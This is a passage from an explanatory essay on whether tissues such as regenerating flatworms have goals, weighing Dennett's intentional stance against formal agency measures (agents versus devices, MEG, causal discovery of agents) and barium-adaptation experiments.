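Pai and colleagues conclude that the right voltage lets in calcium and switches on genes that control eye formation, including *Pax6*. *Pax6* also seems to help maintain the voltage, since interfering with it disrupted the pattern of spots in 76% of the embryos examined.

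### Did anyone need a goal to predict the eye?

The published reasoning is ordinary physiology, and none of its steps involves attributing a goal to the tissue. According to a Tufts University press release, *Researchers discover that changes in bioelectric signals cause tadpoles to grow eyes* (2011), the researchers first saw the spots, then found that the cells there had eye-forming genes switched on, and then guessed that the voltage helped to control those genes. Pai hypothesized that every structure in the body has a voltage range that drives its formation. Other biologists had already turned early embryonic tissue into eye tissue with a mixture of gene-regulating proteins, so it was natural to ask whether a simpler signal would work, and whether it would work far from the head.

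Levin's laboratory responds on its page to the objection that changing ion channels is still control from the bottom up. It says the researchers know which channels to target only because they know that cells respond to the voltage pattern. Many different channels can produce the same result if the voltage is right. This is correct, and it shows that voltage is more useful to measure than the identity of a channel. But a useful summary of many molecular details need not be a goal. Tyre pressure also summarises the movements of many molecules, and a mechanic can correct it without knowing about any of them.

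Attributing a goal could even have led to the wrong prediction. If an embryo's goal is to become a normal tadpole, its gut should not respond to the signal, or should remove the eye afterwards. A defender of the intentional stance could say that the cells wanted to build whatever belonged in their location, and that the altered voltage gave them a false belief about where they were. This account fits the result, but only once someone has discovered which voltage triggers eye formation. It also explains why most of the extra tissue formed in the head, where other signals would have supported the false belief. Standard developmental biology explains that location equally well, because *Pax6* alone can trigger eye formation only in part of the embryo's future nervous system.

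The experiment does support part of Levin's case, because the researchers produced a whole organ without specifying where to put the lens or how to layer the retina. According to his laboratory's page, some bioelectric signals are simple triggers that mean "build whatever goes here" and contain almost none of the details. The button on the washing machine is also a trigger of this kind, so the result is strong evidence that the cells have a built-in routine for making eyes but weak evidence that making an eye is their goal.

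Thinking about goals may still have inspired the work. Levin writes that he had his present direction in mind from the start but kept his public claims close to what his laboratory had published. We can't tell from the experiment whether a laboratory that never thought about goals would have tried it later or not at all.

### A concept without a research programme?

In *Biological agency* (2025), the philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco and his colleague Richard Gawne argue that biologists can do without agency. They accept two kinds of goal-directedness as legitimate. The first is the ability to form new goals, which people have, along with perhaps a few other animals with complex brains. People can also report their goals. The second kind is adaptation, which covers everything else that looks like pursuing a goal. Natural selection explains why an adaptation exists, and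 feedback mechanisms explain how it works. For agency to be a third explanation, it would have to lead to different predictions, and they find no evidence that it does.

DiFrisco and Gawne use wound healing as an example. Saying that a wound closes because the tissue has the goal of healing does not help predict when healing will fail. Researchers can remove a signalling molecule and see whether the wound still closes, but they cannot remove a tissue's agency and leave everything else in place. DiFrisco and Gawne also object to inferring goals from outcomes that organisms reach reliably, since every animal dies and nobody thinks that death is its goal.

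They mainly argue against the view that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Ball replies that many people who write about agency, including him, do not hold this view. He considers the argument a category error because agency is something for biologists to explain, not a rival explanation. Photosynthesis is real even though it consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons. Natural selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but it does not predict which way a particular hare will turn.

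Ball concedes that it is hard to say how to identify a goal that an organism never reaches, and that we have no evidence that all organisms make choices based on desires. His comparison with photosynthesis also shows a weakness in his case, because biologists can measure photosynthesis, for example by the oxygen a plant gives off, but have no agreed measure of agency.

Levin and Resnik (2025) offer a different defence in *A Framework for Conceptualizing Goal-Directedness in Biology and Other Domains*. They treat a statement about a system's goals as a hypothesis about the best way to interact with that system. They argue that we should judge such a hypothesis by whether we can test it and whether it leads to new discoveries, and that explaining a result after someone else has found it is not enough. They describe several recent examples from work on cells, with applications to regeneration,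 birth defects and cancer.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Much of this dispute is about words. DiFrisco and Gawne, Ball, and Levin and Resnik could all accept the account of how voltage leads to an eye. Ball would be willing to call an evolved system of feedback an agent, while DiFrisco and Gawne would call it an adaptation because they think "agency" suggests a mind. The choice of word does not change any prediction about what a flatworm will do after it is cut.

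They also disagree about two matters of fact, one of which is whether attributing goals has led biologists to discoveries they would otherwise have missed. Levin and Resnik say it has, and DiFrisco and Gawne say it has not. The eye experiment does not settle this, because its published reasoning did not require attributing goals.

DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that anyone can detect an organism's goal separately from what the organism ends up doing, unless the organism can report its thoughts. Ball thinks we can in principle detect the processes guiding a pursuit, even when the pursuit fails. He is right about some systems, such as a thermostat, whose dial we can read when the heater is broken. Biologists have not yet found an equivalent of the dial in a flatworm.

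Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) found the dispute still open, with no agreed definition or proper theory of agency. The philosopher Samir Okasha told the magazine that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for the ability to respond flexibly. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, said there is nothing "spooky" about her view and considers it testable. Henry Potter, who has worked on a scientific account of agency, said the best next step would be to develop ways of measuring its different dimensions. The essay takes a side, concluding that a hare running from a fox really is trying to escape.

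Bourrat and Barron would not conclude that tissues have goals even if Levin and Resnik are right that attributing goals to them is useful. They think it can be useful to describe something as if it had a goal when it does not. For example, biologists generate good hypotheses by asking what a structure is for, and evolutionary theorists treat genes as if they were trying to make copies of themselves. Bourrat and Barron consider most tissues poor candidates for having goals because a tissue usually cannot survive unless it is correctly connected to the rest of the body, though they note the success of grafts in flatworms.

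Describing a system as having a goal can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, and so overlooked that the workers collectively control her. Dennett holds that a system has a goal if describing it that way is useful enough, whereas Bourrat and Barron think the description may only be a good shorthand.

### "Built to regrow a head" or "wants a head"

Most successful predictions about tissues need only the design stance. We can predict that a flatworm fragment will grow a new head after an ordinary cut by assuming either that it is built to replace missing ends or that it wants a head. To choose between these assumptions, we need cases in which the usual mechanism would fail but a different action would still produce a head.

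According to Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, explaining a system's behaviour by its goal commits us to saying that the system would have taken a different action if reaching the goal had required it, or if the system had had a different goal. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle does, and would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. Researchers can therefore test such an explanation by changing either the circumstances or the goal while keeping the other the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

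When experimenters change a tissue's circumstances, the results are mixed. Sea urchin half-embryos rarely or never closed into a ball without actin assembly or tight seals between their cells, so they seem to have no other way to close. The tadpoles' displaced jaws took unusual paths, but that may not have required a goal.

Flatworms that regrow their heads in barium are a better candidate. Their ancestors probably never encountered such high levels of barium, so it is hard to see how natural selection could have produced a specific response to it. But cells may have general responses to stress that also work against barium. The claim that the worm wants a head and will find a way also needs a limit, because otherwise we could equally predict that a half-embryo will close without actin. When we predict what people will do, we consider their abilities as well as their wishes. Biologists will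 be able to predict little about tissues from the intentional stance until they can say beforehand which obstacles a tissue can overcome.

Changing a tissue's goal is harder. The two-headed flatworms may count as an example, but nobody can yet give a worm an arbitrary body form as its goal and watch it find a way to grow it.

### Evidence of a real gain

In a fair test, competing groups of researchers, perhaps three, would record their predictions before an experiment and compare them afterward. The experiment should use perturbations that nobody has tried, including some that disable the tissue's usual way of reaching its normal form.

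1. One group would know the tissue's supposed goal, what its cells can sense and do, and which perturbation the experimenters will use.
2. Another would use a detailed model of the mechanism. One is already available for voltage. *HCN2 Rescues brain defects by enforcing endogenous voltage pre-patterns* describes a simulator called BETSE, which calculates how ions move through tissue. Its researchers used it to model the developing frog brain and examine the effects of various interventions, without attributing a goal to the tissue.
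3. The last group would use a simple design rule, such as "fragments replace missing ends unless the treatment is already known to prevent it".

The third group is essential because tissues return to their normal form so often that almost any method would beat random guessing. If the first group did no better than the third, the flatworm's goal, like the lectern's, would add nothing to prediction. If it did better, especially at predicting new routes to the normal form, treating the flatworm as having a goal would meet Dennett's condition. Matching the detailed model with much less information would also count as a gain, since saving effort is a large part of the case for the intentional stance.

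Researchers could test control in a similar way. Two laboratories with equal budgets would try to make a tissue grow a structure that nobody had induced before, and only one would choose its treatments by reasoning about the tissue's goals. The structure has to be new because a laboratory that already knows which voltage induces an eye can produce one without using either approach.

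## Can the predictive gain be measured?

A contest between groups of researchers would be slow and expensive. Calculating the gain from records of what a system did would be cheaper, and there are two well-known ways to do it. One compares the hypothesis that the system has a goal with the hypothesis that it only reacts to its inputs. The other compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing.

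### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two ways of describing any system. A device description lists how the system responds to its inputs, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system does roughly what would best achieve it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground would still leave us to explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights, even though the network only reacts to the board. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat the room when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20°" are about equally simple.

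To calculate which description fits better, an observer starts with even odds and works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under each:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each of these probabilities is a weighted average over many possible goals or rules, so the observer does not need to know in advance which one to test.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared treating it as an agent, which could want any of the balloons and make occasional mistakes, with treating it as a device, which could follow any of about 10¹⁴ rules based on its last move and the square in front of it. The odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles, and an agent by over 900 to one when it went straight to a balloon.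 The odds still strongly favoured an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it set off towards one balloon and then went to another, it looked like an agent if the observer assumed that agents could change their goals, and like a device if not.

This method classifies the stone correctly, whereas the behavioural definitions misclassify a ball in a bowl. A flatworm is harder to classify. Suppose an observer records 200 wounds on flatworm fragments, half facing the missing head and half facing the missing tail. The observer considers two goals, "grow the end that matches the wound" and "grow a head at every wound", each with an unknown error rate. The rival device has a separate, unknown chance of growing a head at each kind of wound.

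If every fragment regrows normally, the odds favour an agent by about 25 to one, because the goal model has one unknown number to fit and the device model has two. If a quarter of the back-facing wounds grow heads instead, the odds favour a device by about seven million to one, because the goal model doesn't explain why all the mistakes occur at one kind of wound.

However, both results depend on how the observer describes the device. Suppose the observer describes it as following one of four fixed rules (grow the matching end, grow the opposite end, always grow a head or always grow a tail), with a single error rate for both kinds of wound. The odds are then exactly even in both cases, however many wounds are observed. The two goals and the four rules make the same predictions, because a system that almost always misses its goal is following the opposite rule.

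Orseau and colleagues also consider a list of devices containing every possible computer program, with shorter programs counting for more. Some of these programs work out the best way to reach a goal and then follow it, so they behave exactly like agents. This limits how much evidence for agency an observer can gather, however long they watch. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones greatly weakens this effect.

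### How much better than chance

MacDermott and colleagues leave out the device and compare the goal with random guessing. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores a policy against a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the system is supposed to prefer it. Since an observer may not know how competent the system is, MEG considers every possible level of success. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves it, because a less random policy would involve assumptions that the utility function does not justify. The score is how much better than chance the best of these model policies predicts what the system does:

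MEG_U(π) = max over π\* of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π\*(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function and π\* is a model policy. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the system has when making it, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the score is in nats.

For a single decision, each model policy chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is zero, it chooses at random. A large positive β makes it nearly always choose the best option, and a large negative β makes it nearly always choose the worst.

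MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a mouse.

1. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or the right of the mouse, which can tell where it is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. The best model policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires a β of ln 2.
3. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
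4. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

They also tested MEG in a simulated world where an agent must reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agent's actions became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

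### Scoring a flatworm

The same calculation works for a flatworm, though this version is only an illustration. Suppose front-facing and back-facing wounds are equally common, and each grows either a head or a tail. We can score three kinds of worm against two utility functions. The first gives +1 if the new end matches the wound and −1 if it does not. The second gives +1 for a head and −1 for a tail, whichever way the wound faces.

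| Worm | Heads at front-facing wounds | Heads at back-facing wounds | MEG for "grow the end that matches the wound" | MEG for "grow a head at every wound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All | None | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two-headed | All | All | 0 | 0.69 |
| Cryptic | All | A quarter | 0.32 | 0.03 |

A two-headed worm scores zero for matching because it grows the matching end half the time, which is no better than chance. A cryptic worm, which looks normal but may grow a second head when cut, matches 87.5% of the time but scores less than half the maximum, because MEG gives a model policy little credit for predicting a mistake.

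All the cryptic worm's mistakes occur at back-facing wounds, but the first utility function treats both kinds of wound alike. A function that weighted mistakes at front-facing wounds five times as heavily as those at back-facing wounds would score 0.41. Increasing that ratio further would add almost nothing, because the score approaches a limit of about 0.412.

A quarter is close to the share of cryptic worms that Durant and colleagues found became two-headed when cut again, which was 23% in plain water and 24.5% in octanol. The plain-water figure, from 155 worms, is consistent with a true rate of roughly 17% to 30%, which would put the matching score between 0.27 and 0.40. Durant and colleagues counted a worm as two-headed if it had at least one eye at each end, and they excluded the few worms with no eyes. Treating each outcome as either a head or a tail therefore simplifies what grew.

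The two-headed quarter could also come from a mixed population, in which three-quarters of the worms always grow the matching end and the rest always grow two heads. In that case, scoring each worm separately would give an average for matching of 0.52 instead of 0.32. Durant and colleagues found that neighbouring pieces can grow different ends, which is evidence against such a mixture.

### The tissue's own output

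These scores are very weak evidence about goals, because the flatworm's new end is both the action and the outcome in this example, whereas the mouse's movement is separate from getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the set of possible utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces.

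In the flatworm example, all four fixed rules get a perfect score for some utility function. A worm that grew a tail at the front and a head at the rear would score 0.69 for "grow the opposite end". If we allow any utility function based on the wound and the new end, the best possible score has a simple formula:

best score = ln 2 − (average uncertainty about the new end, given the wound)

This measures how predictable the result is, and a result can be predictable without a goal. A light switch that is up half the time scores 0.69 for "match the lamp to the switch". Few people would say a light switch has a goal, so MEG used this way fails the first standard for a good definition.

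MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring goal-directedness towards variables that do not include the system's actions. For a flatworm, we could treat the activity of *notum* in the muscle at a wound as the action and the head or tail that grows there as the outcome. This helps only if the same outcome sometimes requires different actions. If *notum* always leads to a head and its absence always leads to a tail, the outcome carries the same information as the action, and the score stays the same.

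### Other choices that change the score

The score also depends on how many possible results we distinguish. Suppose we distinguish four at each wound: a head with two eyes, a head with some other number of eyes, a tail, or a shapeless growth. A normal worm's score for growing the matching end doubles to 1.39, because random guessing now does worse. A two-headed worm's score for the same goal rises from zero to 0.14, although neither worm has changed. This conflicts with the third standard, that arbitrary modelling choices should not change the verdict.

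Leaving a variable out of the utility function can matter even more. If the function depends only on the new end and not on the direction of the wound, a normal worm scores zero for every possible goal, while a two-headed worm still scores 0.69. An observer can also miss a goal by failing to consider it. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in mazes that contained a useless key. The model reached its goal in 98.9% of trials but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. A score for reaching the goal would count those moves only as errors.

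MEG also depends on which situations the observer sees. Normal, cryptic and two-headed worms all grow heads at forward-facing wounds, so if the observer sees only those wounds, all three score 0.69 for both goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, find a limit that does not depend on the choice of score. Even if we assume that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, we can use its past behaviour to predict what it will do in new environments only within certain bounds.

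MEG also gives the same score for the best possible result as for the worst. A worm that grew tails at both ends would score 0.69 for "grow a head at every wound", the same as a two-headed worm. MacDermott and colleagues defend this as a measure of how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, but they also describe a simple correction that makes the score negative when the system does worse than chance. Without the correction, the mix of wounds can distort the score. If 90% of the wounds faced backwards, a normal worm would score 0.37 for growing a head at every wound, because it would do so at only 10% of them.

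To calculate how strongly a tissue's actions are directed towards a more distant outcome, such as survival, we would need to know how well the worm would survive if its cells behaved differently. We cannot learn this by observing normal worms, though suppressing genes such as *wnt1* and *notum* shows some of the effects. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the later outcome. So if the tissue affects survival only through the worm's body form, its MEG score for survival cannot be higher than its score for body form.

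### A goal for every rule

The flatworm example is a small case of a more general result. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. To attribute a goal and beliefs to the system, an observer imagines an environment and an event in it that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's responses make success as likely as possible in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes" about its surroundings and need not resemble the real one.

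The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, any policy is optimal. The paper also proves that a policy is the only optimal one for some attribution exactly when the policy is deterministic. We can construct such an attribution for a normal flatworm by supposing that growing anything except the matching end would make success permanently impossible. The same method works for a light switch or, with suitable inputs and outputs, for a ball rolling into a bowl.

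McGregor and colleagues find that requiring a system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as it receives new information does not help exclude absurd attributions if the system has unlimited memory and reasoning ability. If an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will still be permissible after the next input. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also assume that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has. The goal is to succeed at least once, so if the system has already succeeded, nothing it does next matters, and it may as well plan for the case in which it has not.

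The stance might be more informative for systems with limited abilities. In one puzzle, a driver cannot remember which junctions he has already passed, and his best strategy is to choose at random whether to turn off. A random policy can therefore be the only optimal one for a system with limited memory. This could matter for cryptic worms, whose partly random growth cannot be the only optimal policy for a system without such limits. But nobody has shown that their randomness serves any purpose, and Durant and colleagues attribute it to a disrupted signal.

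*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a stricter test that also considers a system's internal states. We would have to interpret these states as beliefs about hidden features of the environment, then check that the beliefs change rationally and that the system acts optimally on them. In a flatworm, we might try to interpret the voltage pattern as a belief about which end of the body was missing. However, McGregor and colleagues note that related consistency conditions are fairly easy to meet and that the interpretations are never unique.

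McGregor and colleagues call their result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it challenges attempts, such as Orseau and colleagues', to detect agents by special features of their behaviour. The result does not rule out such attempts, because a permissible attribution may still be a poor one. A description of the imagined environment in which any departure from normal behaviour is fatal has to list all of that behaviour, so it is no shorter than a device description. A penalty for length would therefore give us no reason to prefer it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank attributions, and that it omits Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others.

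Penalizing longer descriptions makes little difference when the behaviour is simple. A flatworm has two kinds of wound and two kinds of end, so a description of its goal is about as long as the rule for which end grows at which wound. Describing the goal is more efficient only if the goal accounts for many different responses, as winning does for the moves of a Go program. Evidence that a flatworm has a goal would therefore have to come from many more kinds of perturbation than cuts at the front and rear.

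### Is the score a fact about the worm?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Several interpretations of a system's goal can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and Dennett's account gives no reason to treat one of them as the true one.

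Much of their case concerns how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a flatworm fragment might be directed towards a head, a head with two eyes, or a whole worm. Normal regeneration produces all three, so it fits each possible goal, but experiments can sometimes distinguish between them. The worms that kept extra eyes after surgery are evidence against the goal of a two-eyed head, however we describe it.

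Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a grid with no cheese, where a mouse that wants cheese cannot do better than one that wanders at random. MEG gives both mice a score of zero. Similarly, a tail fragment whose stem cells have been killed by radiation would score zero for growing a head, because nothing its muscle does can produce one. These scores are a serious problem if we take zero to mean that a system has no goal, but MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily show that a goal is absent.

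Another objection is that MEG was designed for a single decision-maker. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other does, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. Tissues may be even harder to score, because muscle cells at opposite ends of a fragment can influence each other through signals.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the result does not rule out a fact about which task a network learned, since someone could probably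 find out by testing it on examples from both tasks and checking which ones it classified correctly.

A good reply to their main argument is that a measurement can depend on a model and still be objective, just as speed depends on a frame of reference. Once we have fixed the wounds, the possible results and the utility function, anyone who calculates correctly will get the same score for the same worm. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that measures like MEG make the observer's interpretation explicit by scoring a system relative to stated candidate goals.

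Dennett did not think that the intentional stance made goals and beliefs merely subjective. In *True Believers*, he calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although we can detect it only by taking the intentional stance. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* includes his example of Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. If they never thought of us as having beliefs and desires, their predictions would still be correct, but they would miss real patterns in our behaviour. Dennett (1991) develops this idea in *Real Patterns*, where he argues that a pattern can be real, even if it is not part of fundamental physics, because it allows an observer to make good predictions without tracking every detail.

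Rajcic and Søgaard are wrong if they mean that the scores depend only on the observer, because flatworm regeneration contains a real pattern. But they are right that a score alone does not reveal a goal. MEG compares the goal only with chance, so it cannot show whether a goal describes regeneration better than a simple design rule does.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations, where an observer can change the conditions and see what persists. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that changing the conditions may help separate a system's true goals from spurious ones.

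## Would a tissue act differently if its actions had different effects?

A normal flatworm scores perfectly at growing the end that matches each wound, and a light switch scores perfectly at matching the lamp to the switch, so observing them under ordinary conditions does not show whether either has a goal. Causal-model definitions require different evidence. Kenton and colleagues start from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to act, and take this to mean that an agent would act differently if it knew its actions had different effects.

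They argue that this avoids two weaknesses in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. First, describing the goal is sometimes no simpler than describing the behaviour, as with flatworm wounds. Second, a comparison based only on actual behaviour may classify a system as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. The causal test works even for a system with two options, because it depends on whether the system switches when the other option becomes better.

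### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues express their definition as a causal model, a set of variables with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse steps. Each has its own mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the object-level variables that affect it.

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the side it didn't choose 25% of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The object-level variables are the mouse's choice, its final position and its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese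 is on the right.

A mouse that goes right gets the cheese in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of trials, and one that goes left gets it in 30%. If the ice changed so that the mouse ended up on its chosen side only 25% of the time, the two figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would go left. It would also go left if the ice stayed the same but the cheese was usually on the left. The mouse's rule therefore depends on what its actions achieve, which makes the mouse an agent.

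The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the same grid many times. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every trial, and the experimenter measures the mouse's rule only after the mouse has finished learning. An intervention on an object-level variable, such as pushing the mouse to the left, applies to a single trial, so the mouse can't change its rule in response.

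### How the algorithm identifies decisions and goals

The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* does not require anyone to specify in advance which part of a system is the agent. It first draws the arrows between variables by holding all but two fixed, changing one of the two and checking whether the other responds. In the mouse example, it draws arrows to the mouse's rule from the chance of slipping and from the location of the cheese.

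These arrows do not show whether the mouse values its position for its own sake or only as a way to get cheese. To find out, the algorithm looks for what Kenton and colleagues call terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V, is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. The mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W after experimenters have cut off W's effects on everything that depends on it.
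2. The mechanism of V stops responding once they have cut off V's own effects.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's rule passes both tests. Nothing in the model depends on the utility, so the first test has no effects to cut off. In the second test, the mouse's choice no longer affects where the mouse goes, so the mouse has no reason to adjust that choice.

The arrow from the chance of slipping fails the first test, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese. Its position is therefore a means of getting the cheese rather than a goal.

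The algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out of it. It assigns connected decisions and utilities to the same agent, so it can count two agents that share a utility as one. If there are no terminal edges, it identifies no agents.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice after any intervention, which few animals do. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm can still find an agent's decisions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The weaker conditions still require a model that includes the goal or a step towards it, and an intervention that changes which policy is best and that the system can respond to.

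### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

In a causal model, a rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent because no arrow leads from the width of the pipe to the size of the rock. A thermostat and a trained policy with frozen weights are not agents for the same reason, since each keeps the same rule when its actions start to have different effects.

The thermostat and the policy both pass if we include their creation processes. The arrow missing from the model of the finished device appears when the model also includes whatever produced the device. Kenton and colleagues admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it.

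Some machines can adjust without their designers changing them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) contrasts a thermostat, which responds only to the current temperature and its setting, with advanced robotic grippers that partly compensate when one gripper becomes less responsive to its controls. A robot with such grippers seems to pass the causal test by itself. But we could also describe it as following a single, more complicated rule that depends partly on its recent failures, in which case its policy never changed. The same ambiguity arises with cells.

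### Why cutting a flatworm is not enough

According to Lobo and colleagues, the classical literature documents almost every conceivable way to cut a planarian, and most cuts lead to a complete worm. These experiments show that planarians regenerate, but not that they meet the causal definition, because a cut changes only the starting state. Cells that follow fixed feedback rules could rebuild the worm from any of these fragments, and further cuts would not show whether the rules can change. Newts with enlarged cells are a closer case, but a fixed rule about when cells stop dividing could explain why the newts are still a normal size.

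Suppressing *notum* alters the worm's normal way of making a head, and worms grow tails in place of heads instead of finding another way to make them. This is weak evidence against the idea that worms adjust their policy, because suppressing a gene disables an action instead of changing its effect, and the worm may have no alternative. A better test would change the effect of the cells' actions while leaving the cells able to act, and would last long enough for them to respond.

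### Flatworms that regrow their heads in barium

The experiment that comes closest uses barium chloride, which blocks potassium channels and so disturbs the voltage across cell membranes. *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues, 2019) describes how the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* responds. The head's membrane voltage drops sharply, and the tissue at the front of the worm dies. If the worm stays in fresh barium solution, it grows a new head that has a normal voltage and tolerates the barium.

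The researchers compared gene activity in these new heads with that in ordinary worms. According to the experiment's DDBJ data record, *Regenerative adaptation to electrochemical perturbation in planaria*, the worms spent 35 days in barium before the researchers cut off the regrown heads and extracted RNA from batches of 25 worms. The record lists three batches per treatment, although another line mentions only two. It emphasises changes in channels and pumps that could move positive ions by other routes, including a potassium channel that barium does not block.

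Pooling the worms gave an average, so the results could not show whether every worm had changed the expression of the same genes. To find out, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin sequenced worms individually (*Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, 2026). They put 50 worms in separate dishes of barium solution and 35 in separate dishes of spring water. Most of the worms in barium lost their heads and grew new ones. Some died, but the researchers do not report how many.

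After 23 days, they sequenced three groups:

- 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium
- six worms that had stayed intact in water
- six worms that had grown in water from tail pieces, which flatworms shed naturally when they reproduce by splitting

The last group helps to separate the effects of barium from those of regrowth, which the 2019 experiment had not done.

Of 39,721 genes, 69 were more active in the barium worms than in the intact ones and 63 were less active, about 0.3% in total. The tail-grown worms differed from the intact worms in the activity of 1,853 genes, so growing from a tail piece had a much larger effect than adapting to barium. Of the 132 genes that changed in barium, 42 had changed in the same direction in the tail-grown worms. The genes that became more active in barium included one for a proton channel, one that regulates chloride channels and one for part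 of an ion pump.

The total of 132 is far smaller than the roughly 2,700 transcripts that Chis-Ciure and Levin used to calculate the worm's search efficiency. But the larger figure came from heads alone, and sequencing whole worms can miss changes that occur only in the head.

Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two formed a second cluster. Kapsetaki and colleagues describe these as two possible solutions, though they warn that a cluster of two worms is only suggestive. They did not find the wide range of patterns we might expect if each worm had found its own solution. The barium worms varied more than the tail-grown worms, but any difference in variation between the barium worms and the intact ones was not statistically significant.

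In a second experiment, Kapsetaki and colleagues compared three worms that had regrown their heads in isolation with 12 that had regrown theirs in groups of 30. Only two transcripts differed consistently, so the worms do not seem to need one another to find a solution.

### Barium in the causal model

Barium is a better test than a cut because it changes what a cell achieves by making potassium channels, and it does so for weeks. The experiment fits the structure of the mouse example fairly well:

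| Part of the model | Mouse on ice | Flatworm in barium |
|---|---|---|
| Possible decision | Going left or right | Making particular ion channels and pumps |
| Mechanism of the decision | The mouse's rule for choosing | The cells' rule for which channels and pumps to make |
| Intermediate result | The mouse's final position | The voltage across the cell membranes |
| Mechanism of the intermediate result | The chance of slipping | How channels and pumps affect the voltage |
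| Possible utility | Getting the cheese | Having a living head |
| Mechanism of the utility | Where the cheese tends to be | How the head's survival depends on the voltage |

In this model, barium intervenes on the mechanism that determines the voltage. It stops potassium channels from letting ions through, much as a step to the right no longer takes the mouse to the right. The change lasts long enough for the cells to respond by changing their gene activity, and the new head survives in barium, where the old one died. The experiment therefore meets several of the conditions for finding an agent.

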